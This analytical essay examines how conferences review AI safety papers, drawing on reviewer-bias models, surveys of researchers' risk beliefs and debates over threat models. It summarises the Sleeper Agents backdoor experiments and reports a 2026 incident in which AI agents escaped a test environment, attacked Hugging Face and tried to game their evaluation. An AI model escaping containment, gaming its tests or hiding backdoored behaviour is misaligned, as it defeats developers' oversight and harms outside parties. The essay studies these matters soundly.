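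The area chairs' ratings may also partly reflect the length of the reviews. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues) took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and padded them with repeated instructions and copied abstracts. Evaluators who saw a padded version gave it 4.29 out of 7 on average, while those who saw the original gave it 3.73. The novices' reviews were two-thirds longer than the main pool's, though presumably not because of padding.

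The main problem with applying this experiment to safety papers is that the novices were new to reviewing, but not necessarily to the subject. General reviewers of safety papers often have reviewing experience but don't know the threat. Careful selection and mentoring seem to make up for a lack of reviewing experience, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would make up for not knowing the threat.

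### Expertise as a trade between bias and variance

A simple model helps to compare these results. Suppose a paper has a true merit *q*, and reviewer *i* gives it the score

$$s_i=q+b+e_i$$

where *b* is a bias that the whole panel shares and *e_i* is the reviewer's own random error, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The average score of *n* reviewers then misses the true merit by *b* plus the average of their random errors. If those errors are independent, the expected squared error is

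$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{s}-q)^2\right]=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

A larger panel shrinks the second term but does not change the first. The table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to three kinds of panel.

| Panel | Bias | Standard deviation | Error with 3 reviewers | Error with 12 | Error with an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased non-experts | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
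| Experts | 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Non-experts who share a bias against an unfamiliar threat | −1 | 2 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 1 |

With three reviewers, the experts do best despite their bias, because their scores are much less noisy. This agrees with Li's finding that expertise can make up for some favouritism. Seven unbiased non-experts do about as well as three experts, and in panels of more than twelve, they do better than the same number of experts. However, no conference can assign that many reviewers to each paper.

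If non-experts share a bias, the error never falls below 1, however many of them read the paper. Two experts would have an error of 0.75. Replacing one of three such non-experts with an expert whose bias is +0.5 lowers the error from 2.33 to 1.25. But that expert's score alone would also have an error of 1.25, so averaging it with the other two does not reduce the error. An area chair who recognises the expert can do better than the average by giving that review more weight.

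Cortes and Lawrence fitted a similar model to the 2014 NeurIPS scores. They split the variance of a score into a part common to everyone who reviewed the paper (1.28), a part for the reviewer's general severity (0.24), and a part for the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). About half of the variance left after correcting for severity was therefore individual opinion. Averaging three reviewers' scores would reduce the variance from individual opinion from 1.27 to 0.42.

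Cortes and Lawrence call the part of a score that reviewers have in common objective quality, but it would also include any bias that all reviewers share. Duplicate committees can't expose such a bias, because both draw on the same pool and would make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references, which would agree with each other and still be wrong. They add that if errors are unavoidable, some inconsistency can be useful, since it may keep one type of paper from being rejected every time. A safety paper that most general reviewers undervalue might get in through a lucky assignment of reviewers, or on its second submission.

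### When experts disagree about the risk itself

The model assumes that a paper has a true merit on which good reviewers would converge. This was reasonable in the seed-grant competition, at least about the harm, because reviewers could disagree about whether a proposal would help patients but not about whether the disease existed. With some safety papers, reviewers disagree about whether the harm could happen at all.

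In another example with invented numbers, a paper deserves a 5 if its threat is real and a 2 if it isn't, and every reviewer scores it according to what they believe. If 20% of general reviewers believe in the threat, a large panel of them will average 2.6, which is 2.4 too low if the threat is real and 0.6 too high if it isn't. If 80% of specialists believe in it, they will average 4.4, which is 0.6 too low or 2.4 too high. Adding reviewers only makes the estimate of each group's opinion more precise. We can't tell which group is less biased without knowing whether the threat is real. Surveys can measure how many machine learning researchers take such threats seriously.

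People often study a threat because they think it is real, so belief and expertise are also hard to separate. If Li's result held for AI safety, deception specialists would be better than others at telling good deception papers from bad ones, but would rate such papers too highly overall. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it. A trial that randomly assigned safety papers to specialists or general reviewers would not fully settle the question. Boudreau argues that an experiment cannot change one attribute of a reviewer while holding the rest fixed, so the trial would change both the panel's knowledge and its beliefs.

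NeurIPS 2021 provides a little evidence on how consistently general reviewers judge harm. Two committees reviewed the same 882 papers, and reviewers could flag a paper for ethics review, for instance because of discrimination, privacy or inappropriate applications. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that one committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only 3 in common. The committees agreed far more often on which papers to accept, with about half of each committee's accepted papers also accepted by the other. The numbers of flags are small, and reviewers were unsure what they were supposed to flag, so part of the disagreement may be about the instructions. Like the limitations field on ICML's form, the flags concern only harm from the research itself. Still, the result is some reason to expect judgements about harm to be noisier than ordinary verdicts.

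The evidence borrowed from other fields applies to some parts of a safety paper better than others. In the invented paper on deceptive answers, an expert might notice that the authors tuned their method on the test questions. This resembles the errors that statisticians and librarians look for in medical manuscripts, and an expert who finds it will probably lower the score, with good reason. But the specialist and the training researcher may well give different scores on whether a small model's deceptive answers have anything to do with a future system hiding its aims, and none of these experiments can show which of them to trust.

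## What do machine learning researchers know and believe about the risks?

A general reviewer who doubts a threat may never have heard the argument for it, or may know the argument and find it weak. Surveys give some idea of how common each case is. Conferences recruit many of their reviewers from people who have published conference papers, and several researchers have surveyed this group about what they know or believe about AI risk. None of the surveys included questions about a particular paper, so they don't show how these people judge papers as reviewers.

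### How many know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how familiar machine learning researchers are with AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded. The sample of 111 also included PhD students and a few safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Participants rated how well they knew eight concepts on a five-step scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Nearly everyone knew machine learning algorithms and logistic regression. The table gives the share who had at most heard of each of the other six.

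| Concept | Meaning | All | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to control and evaluate AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 70% |
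| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Graphs that show which variables in a statistical model depend directly on each other | 41% | 44% |

Familiarity with instrumental convergence, an AI safety concept, can fairly be compared with familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, a machine learning concept, because Field classed each as specific to its field but not highly specialised. Among academics, 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, compared with 26% for empirical risk minimisation.

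In Field's results, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match these results.

The concept matters for the hypothetical paper on deceptive answers because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid retraining that would change that goal, and so may have a reason to hide the goal. A reviewer who has never seen this argument may not understand why a model would conceal anything.

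However, some researchers know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about the term.

If a conference drew four academics at random from a pool like Field's, there would be a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that none of them knew more than the name. Affinity scores should select more knowledgeable reviewers than a random draw would. But people interested in safety may have been more likely to answer Field's survey, in which case the true share of unfamiliar reviewers is higher.

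### Does unfamiliarity explain doubt?

Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Some other gaps were wider. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

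Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample may also account for much of the correlation. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. There were probably only seven safety researchers, because all nine averages that Field gives for them are multiples of one seventh. Still, seven people who differ so much from the rest could produce a good part of such a small correlation.

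Field also tried to change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news story about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could be due to chance. One might expect a larger shift if people doubted mainly because they hadn't encountered the argument, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text.

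### What conference authors believe

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run much larger surveys of what researchers expect from AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2023 survey, answered by 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. AI Impacts collected answers for the next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, announcing them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the results in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

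The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reuses the question and gives the mean answer for 2023.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability | 5% | 10% |
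| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who gave at least 10% | 41% to 51%, depending on the version | 51%, all versions together |
| Share who want more priority for AI safety research | 70% | 72% |

The doubling of the median makes the change look larger than it was. In 2023, 47% of respondents to this version of the question answered 10% or more. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median could jump from 5% to 10% once that share passed one half.

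The spread of answers is more informative for peer review. In 2024, about half of the respondents put the probability below 10%, while 26% put it at 25% or more, so two reviewers of the same paper can easily hold very different views of the risk it addresses. Optimists can also take the danger seriously. In 2023, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

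The wide support for safety research covers many kinds of risk. Portfolio.hu reports that in 2024, 83% of researchers surveyed considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. A reviewer who wants more safety research might still think a paper on deepfakes is more important than one on AI systems that conceal their goals.

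Another question from 2023 comes closer to what reviewers judge under significance. Grace and colleagues summarised computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

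The 2023 survey also gives some reason to expect scepticism towards authors who warn of such threats. 55% of respondents said that people's concerns over future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. But the respondents may have been thinking of the general public rather than other researchers.

### Response bias and wording

Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not respond, and those who did may worry more than the rest. *Views on AI Existential Risk* gives an extreme example of what self-selection might do. The audience at a public Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question, though the wording and date also differed.

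In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace argues that such bias can't explain the 5% median in 2023. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress without mentioning risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as everyone else. This is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the result, although it doesn't show what non-respondents think.

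The same finding is evidence that unfamiliarity is not the main source of doubt. If it were, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have given clearly higher estimates than those who had barely considered it, but their estimates were only similar or somewhat higher.

The wording of survey questions is a more serious problem. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task and, separately, when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The forecasts for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116, respectively, even though the two events sound nearly the same. AI Impacts mentions an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered the ordinary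 question. Grace replies that nobody else seems to have found such an effect, and that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

Survey results also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe in that survey could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, both far short of extinction. In an earlier survey of ICML and NeurIPS authors, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. It is safer to conclude that many authors take the possibility seriously than to rely on an exact number.

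The answers from December 2024 are also old for this field. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of the 103 researchers surveyed by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. That sample is too small to show whether opinion has shifted.

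Even a perfect survey of researchers' beliefs about risk would not predict their reviews. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% may still think that the invented paper's small model has nothing to do with it, and one who puts it at zero may like the paper because deceptive chatbots mislead customers. But the surveys suggest that panels would more often lack someone familiar with safety concepts than someone who thinks the risk is substantial. By the 2024 figures, only about 6% of randomly drawn panels of four would consist entirely of people who put the risk below 10%, compared with the 24% of academic panels on which nobody would know instrumental convergence beyond its name.

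### Unfamiliarity and disagreement

Suppose two reviewers of the invented paper both write that its threat is speculative. One has never heard the argument that a system might hide its goals to keep them from being changed. The other knows the argument well but thinks that language models have no goals of their own. Only the first lacks expertise, but an area chair can't learn this from their reviews or confidence scores.

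An area chair could ask each reviewer who rejects the argument to restate it and name the step that fails. A reviewer who replies that machines will never become conscious and hate people has misunderstood the argument, which requires neither consciousness nor hatred. Once they understand it, they may change their mind or find a better objection, but a reviewer who already understands the argument will need new evidence to be persuaded.

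Field's results contain a little direct evidence that some researchers know the argument for instrumental convergence and reject its conclusion. Among respondents who knew the concept well or fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, compared with 41% of the others. The sample was small, so 29% is only about seven people.

Unfamiliarity can also make a reviewer too generous. Someone who believes AI is dangerous but has never considered concealment may take the invented paper's result at face value, while a well-informed sceptic would know to ask whether the model had merely learned to hide its deception.

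Reviewers who doubt claims about AI risk may be judging them competently. Field cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach to AI safety with a philosophical one. Engineers start from current systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to grow. Philosophers consider the limiting case of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible today. Machine learning reviewers normally expect experimental support for empirical claims, and expecting the same from a safety paper isn't obviously a mistake. One of Field's respondents complained that the assigned reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

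The sceptic can also point out that nobody has shown much skill at forecasting such risks. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. They also cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. A reviewer with a low estimate therefore holds a view similar to that of many skilled forecasters.

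This is a good reason not to treat belief in a threat as a sign of expertise. It is a weaker reason for rejecting papers, since even a few percent would be a very high probability for a disaster of this size. What counts as speculative also changes. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". SMARTmania reports that about 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it. A reviewer can no longer dismiss goal-directed behaviour by AI systems as purely hypothetical, although the attack doesn't prove that the agents had lasting aims of their own.

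### Judging a paper on its premise

A sceptical reviewer can also judge a paper conditionally on its premise. Mathematicians do this when they referee a theorem that assumes the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved. They check whether the conclusion follows and how much it would matter, and they needn't believe the hypothesis. Grace and colleagues took the same approach when they asked researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to estimate the long-run effects. Some 2,700 researchers answered, though answering such a question is easier than reviewing a whole paper whose premise one thinks is false.

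If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *v*₁ the paper's merit if it is and *v*₀ its merit if it isn't, the expected merit is

$$V = p\,v_1 + (1-p)\,v_0$$

The paper in the earlier example is worth 5 if the threat is real and 2 otherwise. A reviewer who thinks the threat 20% likely gives it 2.6, and one who thinks it 80% likely gives it 4.4, even though they agree about the work. An area chair who sees only the 2.6 can't tell whether the paper is a strong one about an unlikely threat or a mediocre one about a likely threat, since a paper worth 2.75 if the threat is real and 2 otherwise also gets 2.6 when *p* = 0.8. If the reviewers gave *v*₁ and *v*₀ separately, the area chair would see that they disagreed only about the threat, and could apply the same *p* to every paper that relied on that threat.

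Somebody still has to choose a value for *p*, because conferences have limited room and a flawless paper about an impossible threat shouldn't displace a good paper about a real one. If reviewers judge papers conditionally, the area chair or the conference has to make this choice instead, and they may be no better informed.

Judging a paper on the assumption that its premise is true requires a premise clear enough to reason from. Mathematicians can derive results from the Riemann hypothesis without knowing whether it is true, because it is stated precisely. The premise that "AI systems may conceal their aims" doesn't specify how a system would acquire those aims or what it would have to understand to hide them. A reviewer needs to know both to decide whether a small model's test results would matter if the premise were true. A sceptic who knows the argument can fill in these details or ask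 the authors for them, but a reviewer who has never encountered it may not notice that they are missing.

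## Can reviewers tell whether a threat model is realistic?

Conference reviewers sometimes object that a safety paper's threat model is unrealistic. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) provides some direct evidence of what they object to and how much their objections count. To find out whether AI-written reviews raise the same concerns as official ones, Jin split the official reviews of 48 AI safety and alignment papers from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025 into 670 separate concerns.

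### The concerns in 48 safety papers

Jin used language models to extract each concern and record how the area chair judged it after the authors responded. A concern is decisive if the area chair treated it as sufficient reason to reject the paper. Decisive concerns made up 79 of the total (12%), about three for each of the 24 rejected papers. The 24 accepted papers had none by definition.

The sample is far from typical. Jin started with about 2,950 papers and kept only those with at least three substantive reviews, a clear decision with stated reasons, and at least two specific technical objections. This removed careless reviews and vague decisions, so the papers in the sample were probably reviewed better than most safety papers. Half of the papers (24) were accepted, and 15 of those were spotlights or orals, which conferences reserve for papers they especially like. Most of the rejected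 papers came from ICLR, and most of the accepted ones came from the other two conferences. Jin warns that the sample can't support estimates for safety papers in general.

Jin also doesn't count how many of the 670 concerns were about threat models. The appendices do describe some of the concerns, including these:

| Paper | Decision | Concerns in the official reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A defence for language models (D) | Rejected | Extends existing methods; compares itself with few other defences; tests only two language models |
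| A safety benchmark (E) | Spotlight | Unclear how simulated tests inform real-world risk; the AI judge often disagrees with people |
| A set of attacks on AI agents (F) | Accepted | Attacks resemble earlier work; threat model seems unrealistic |
| A benchmark of AI research ability (G) | Spotlight | Tasks are small; measures only full automation, although an agent might do 90% of the work |

All three concerns listed for Paper D were decisive, and any reviewer of machine learning papers could have raised them. The doubts about real-world relevance were all about accepted papers, where no objection could count as decisive. These cases don't show that area chairs care less about realism, because Jin chose them to compare AI reviewers and doesn't describe most of the 79 decisive concerns.

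A reviewer of Paper F thought its threat model made unrealistic assumptions about large platforms such as the BBC. The conference accepted the paper anyway. The area chair may have thought the reviewer was wrong, or the point was right but didn't matter much. Judging which of these is true would presumably take some knowledge of how well such platforms protect what they publish, which few machine learning researchers have.

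### How AI reviewers weighed such concerns

Jin ran four public AI review systems on the same papers. Two of them ran on both Claude Opus and GPT-4o, making six combinations of system and model. Two systems noticed the problem with Paper F's threat model, and one made essentially the same objection as the human reviewer.

They were much worse at deciding how much a concern should count. On accepted papers, the six combinations treated between 10% and 55% of their own concerns as decisive. The combination that found the largest share of decisive concerns on rejected papers (68%) marked 49% of its own concerns as decisive on accepted papers and 52% on rejected ones, so its severity ratings barely distinguished the two groups. Another system found 64% of the official concerns about Paper F, but recommended rejection after overstating a minor point about presentation and playing down a major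 one about method.

In another case, an AI system reviewed a benchmark that tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks on the web. It recommended rejection and objected that every task used openly harmful language, so a simple filter would catch them all, whereas a more realistic attacker would disguise the request. The objection is sensible, but whether it justifies rejection depends on the paper's claim. A benchmark of open requests can show whether an agent refuses when someone asks plainly, which some agents may fail to do, but it can't show that an agent withstands a determined attacker.

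Jin's examples of decisive and non-decisive concerns contain a similar contrast. One decisive concern is that an attack's measured success may not lead to real-world harm. A non-decisive one is that scoring an agent's steps separately may miss their overall effect. These doubts are nearly the same but carry different weights. However, another example closely matches an AI-written review, so it isn't clear that people raised all of these concerns.

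The figures for the AI reviewers are approximate because three of the four systems don't label the severity of their concerns, so Jin's software inferred it from the wording. GPT-4o was already an old model when Jin ran the tests in early 2026, and newer models may weigh concerns better.

### How small changes to images became the standard

Research on adversarial examples offers a much longer record of how a field handles an unrealistic threat model. It began with the discovery that a tiny change to a photo can make a model mislabel it. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a picture of a cat that a model classifies correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the model is 99% confident that the picture shows guacamole.

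Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain how this became a standard test. If a researcher alters an image heavily, someone has to decide what it now shows. If the change is small enough, the original label must still be right, and a computer can do the scoring. Researchers therefore limited the size of the change δ:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}<\epsilon$$

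Here δᵢ is the change to pixel *i*, and *p* determines how the changes add up. With *p* = 2 this is ordinary distance, while for very large *p* only the biggest change to a single pixel matters. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may make any change smaller than ε.

Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce this measure, later coauthored a paper with Gilmer and colleagues. They report that he and his original collaborators intended the measure as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Instead, the most successful defences optimised the measure directly and did not seem to help against other kinds of attack. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, well over fifty papers had used these rules, and many of them described the threat as a security problem.

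The measure doesn't capture what people notice. Shifting a photo sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but counts as a large change, and two images at the same distance from an original can look very different. But Gilmer and colleagues mainly object that real attackers rarely face a limit on this distance. They sorted attacks by what the attacker may submit and looked for a plausible example of each type.

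| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Anything | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |
| Anything with the required content | Spam that has to deliver an advertisement |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A banned person in disguise, walking past a camera and guards |
| An altered version that keeps the content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| An altered version that nobody can tell from the original | None found |

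People who watch an illegal stream don't mind if the picture has an odd border, and a spammer can design an image from scratch. Neither the streamer nor the spammer has to start from a random image and change it imperceptibly. Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real product or service for which this requirement was convincing, although an attacker might sometimes benefit from being subtle.

Their best-known example is the stop sign. Papers often justified their focus on small changes by describing an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. But an attacker can instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Makers of self-driving cars must allow for missing signs anyway, because signs also fall over in the wind.

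An unrealistic threat model can make a defence look more useful than it is. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by *c* percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by *g* points. If *a* is the share of inputs that come from an attacker of the assumed kind, the defence improves overall accuracy only if

$$a\,g>(1-a)\,c, \quad\text{which means}\quad a>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

A hypothetical defence that lowers accuracy by 2 points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 26 points on attacked ones breaks even when about 7.1% of inputs are attacks. Gilmer and colleagues cite a real comparison in which one defence was worth using only if the assumed attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice at any rate of attack. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't, but it replaces a vague doubt about realism with a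 number that authors can defend.

A general reviewer could have spotted the trouble with the stop sign using only common sense, and perhaps many did. But once dozens of papers share a threat model, a new paper can justify it by citing the others, and a reviewer who knows that literature may see the standard set-up as a sign of competence. Gilmer and colleagues observe that clear, measurable rules made follow-up papers easier to produce. A paper with a more realistic but unfamiliar attacker would have had no established results for comparison.

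### What attackers do in practice

Reviewers can't tell from common sense how real attackers behave. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A gradient is a calculation of how each small change to an input would affect the model's error, and the usual way to make adversarial examples is to follow it.

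They then obtained data from a security company whose software uses machine learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Some of the others evaded the detector with decades-old tricks.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. An attacker who computed the right change might make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would not be among the uncertain ones. An incident database also contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence and end their slides on the question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

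They also examined how researchers measure the money and effort an attack takes. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually count queries instead, which are the inputs an attacker tries on the system. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while a team that used 608 submitted first. The winning attack may have taken many more hours of skilled work, which a query count doesn't measure.

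The 88 papers appeared at security conferences, whose reviewers should know more about attackers than general reviewers do. Yet the papers they accepted mostly ignored what an attack would cost. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that the papers' findings are still significant, so the reviewers weren't necessarily wrong to accept them. But their expertise in security evidently did not make them insist on realistic costs.

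In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build AI systems how much access outsiders have to those systems. They recruited participants through social media, online communities and personal contacts. All six kinds of attack they considered were possible for at least some of the systems, but research papers tended to assume more access than outsiders usually get.

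Many papers on adversarial examples assume that the attacker can inspect the model itself and submit inputs to it. Only 4.1% of participants, about 11 people, reported that outsiders could do both. If the attacker needs no access to the model's internals, the share rises to 34.6%. This still leaves the question of how many queries the system allows:

| Queries allowed | Share of participants | Papers on attacks without access to the model |
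|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% | – |

About 19% of participants didn't answer. The table sorts 11 papers from an earlier survey by the fewest queries their attacks needed. Most fall in a range that few systems use as a limit, but the attacks apply to more systems than this suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more. Such an attack would be possible on about 24% of participants' systems, the sum of the last three rows. The figures are from 2023 and cover only access by outsiders, not by employees or thieves who have copied the model.

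These threat models are therefore unrealistic for most systems but realistic for a substantial minority, and no reviewer could have known the proportions without a survey.

### When an unrealistic attack is still useful

Carlini agrees that the picture of the cat is "not a real threat", because nobody will attack a model to make it mistake a cat for guacamole. But he thinks the picture reveals something fundamental about how easily machine learning models can fail in settings that do matter. Goodfellow adds a similar reservation to the paper he wrote with Gilmer. He says that studying small changes can be useful basic research if it explains how neural networks work, and that it may help security later.

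Carlini also argues that thinking about an attacker is a good way to estimate the worst case. If someone who is trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model won't do it by accident either. The argument has a condition, though. Let *A* be the inputs that the attacker may use and *R* the inputs that occur in reality, and let *L* be the size of the error. Then

$$\max_{x\in R}L(x)\le\max_{x\in A}L(x)\quad\text{if } R\subseteq A$$

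The worst failure an attacker can cause is an upper limit on what can go wrong by accident only if the attacker could have used every input that might occur. An attacker who can submit anything meets this condition, but one who may only make tiny changes to existing photos does not, because real inputs also include fallen signs and spam designed from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for recognising handwritten digits that nobody had broken under the usual rules, and it failed every time when they altered the background without limiting the size of the change. Carlini's argument therefore supports threat models with very powerful imaginary attackers better than it supports the one that became standard.

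If a strong enough attacker can't break a model, that's reassuring. But a successful attack doesn't show that the model would fail the same way by accident, because the attack may need an input that nobody would otherwise type.

Whether a reviewer should demand a realistic attacker depends on what the paper claims. A paper on why models process images differently from people doesn't need one, but a paper that claims to make self-driving cars safer does. Gilmer and colleagues ask authors who make such safety claims either to adopt a realistic attacker or to give a different reason for their work. Reviewers who reject every paper with an unrealistic attack would lose some good basic research, but if they accept the basic-research argument too readily, they would let authors claim a security benefit they haven't shown.

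### Threats from systems that don't exist yet

Grosse and colleagues could survey practitioners because the practitioners' systems already exist, but nobody can do this for a future AI system that hides its aims. The reaction to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, shows how people can agree on an experiment but disagree about its threat model.

The researchers trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared in the prompt, and then to behave badly. Security researchers call this a backdoor. They then gave the models the usual training for safe behaviour and found that the backdoor often survived. They related this to two scenarios. In one, somebody plants a backdoor in a model. In the other, a model develops aims of its own and behaves well during training to keep them.

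Critics replied that security researchers had studied backdoors for years and already knew they were hard to remove. One had been recommending the topic since about 2019 and had helped run competitions on it that drew thousands of submissions. This critic thought *Sleeper Agents* received far more attention than similar work mainly because it came with a story about advanced AI. The experiment did not show that such a model was likely to arise. A malicious person could easily be imagined planting a backdoor, but it is much harder to argue that one would develop naturally.

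One defender of the paper replied that it did more than confirm what everyone knew, because its experiments had not found that backdoors were always hard to remove. The paper reported that backdoors survived best in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Another defender thought that newcomers to the field could reasonably use a paper's connection to a serious threat to decide what to read, since they can't read everything.

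The answer depends partly on the threat model. For planted backdoors, the experiment closely follows the route to harm: one person inserts the behaviour, another trains the model further, and the experiment tests whether the behaviour survives. This route is also realistic, since 48.1% of participants in Grosse and colleagues' survey took models from third parties and trained them further. For a model that develops hidden aims, the likelihood of such behaviour is in dispute, and the researchers had to insert it by hand. Their result bears on whether later training would remove the behaviour if it arose, but not on whether it would arise.

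The story about hidden aims still influenced the research. Someone interested only in planted backdoors would have had less reason to train models to reason about deceiving their developers. If the authors had added the story after an ordinary study of backdoors, it would have changed only the introduction. The critics do have a good case about attention. Mentioning a larger catastrophe doesn't make a result stronger evidence, and a reviewer shouldn't give it a higher score for that.

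A general reviewer who knows the literature on backdoors may see only a familiar result, much as the reviewers of Paper F complained that its attacks repackaged known ideas. A reviewer who knows only the story about hidden aims may think the result is newer than it is.

### Realism depends on the date

A threat can also become realistic after reviewers have submitted their reviews. Reviewers for ICML 2026 finished in mid-March. One of them could have written that AI agents attacking an outside company during a test was a hypothetical scenario, and few people would have disagreed. That objection would be out of date after the July attack on Hugging Face, on which both OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have published reports.

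The incident is good evidence for the threat models in papers about systems that cheat on their evaluations or leave the environment they are supposed to stay in, because the agents were mainly trying to game their test. It is much weaker evidence for Cotra's account of a system that waits until its developers have less control.

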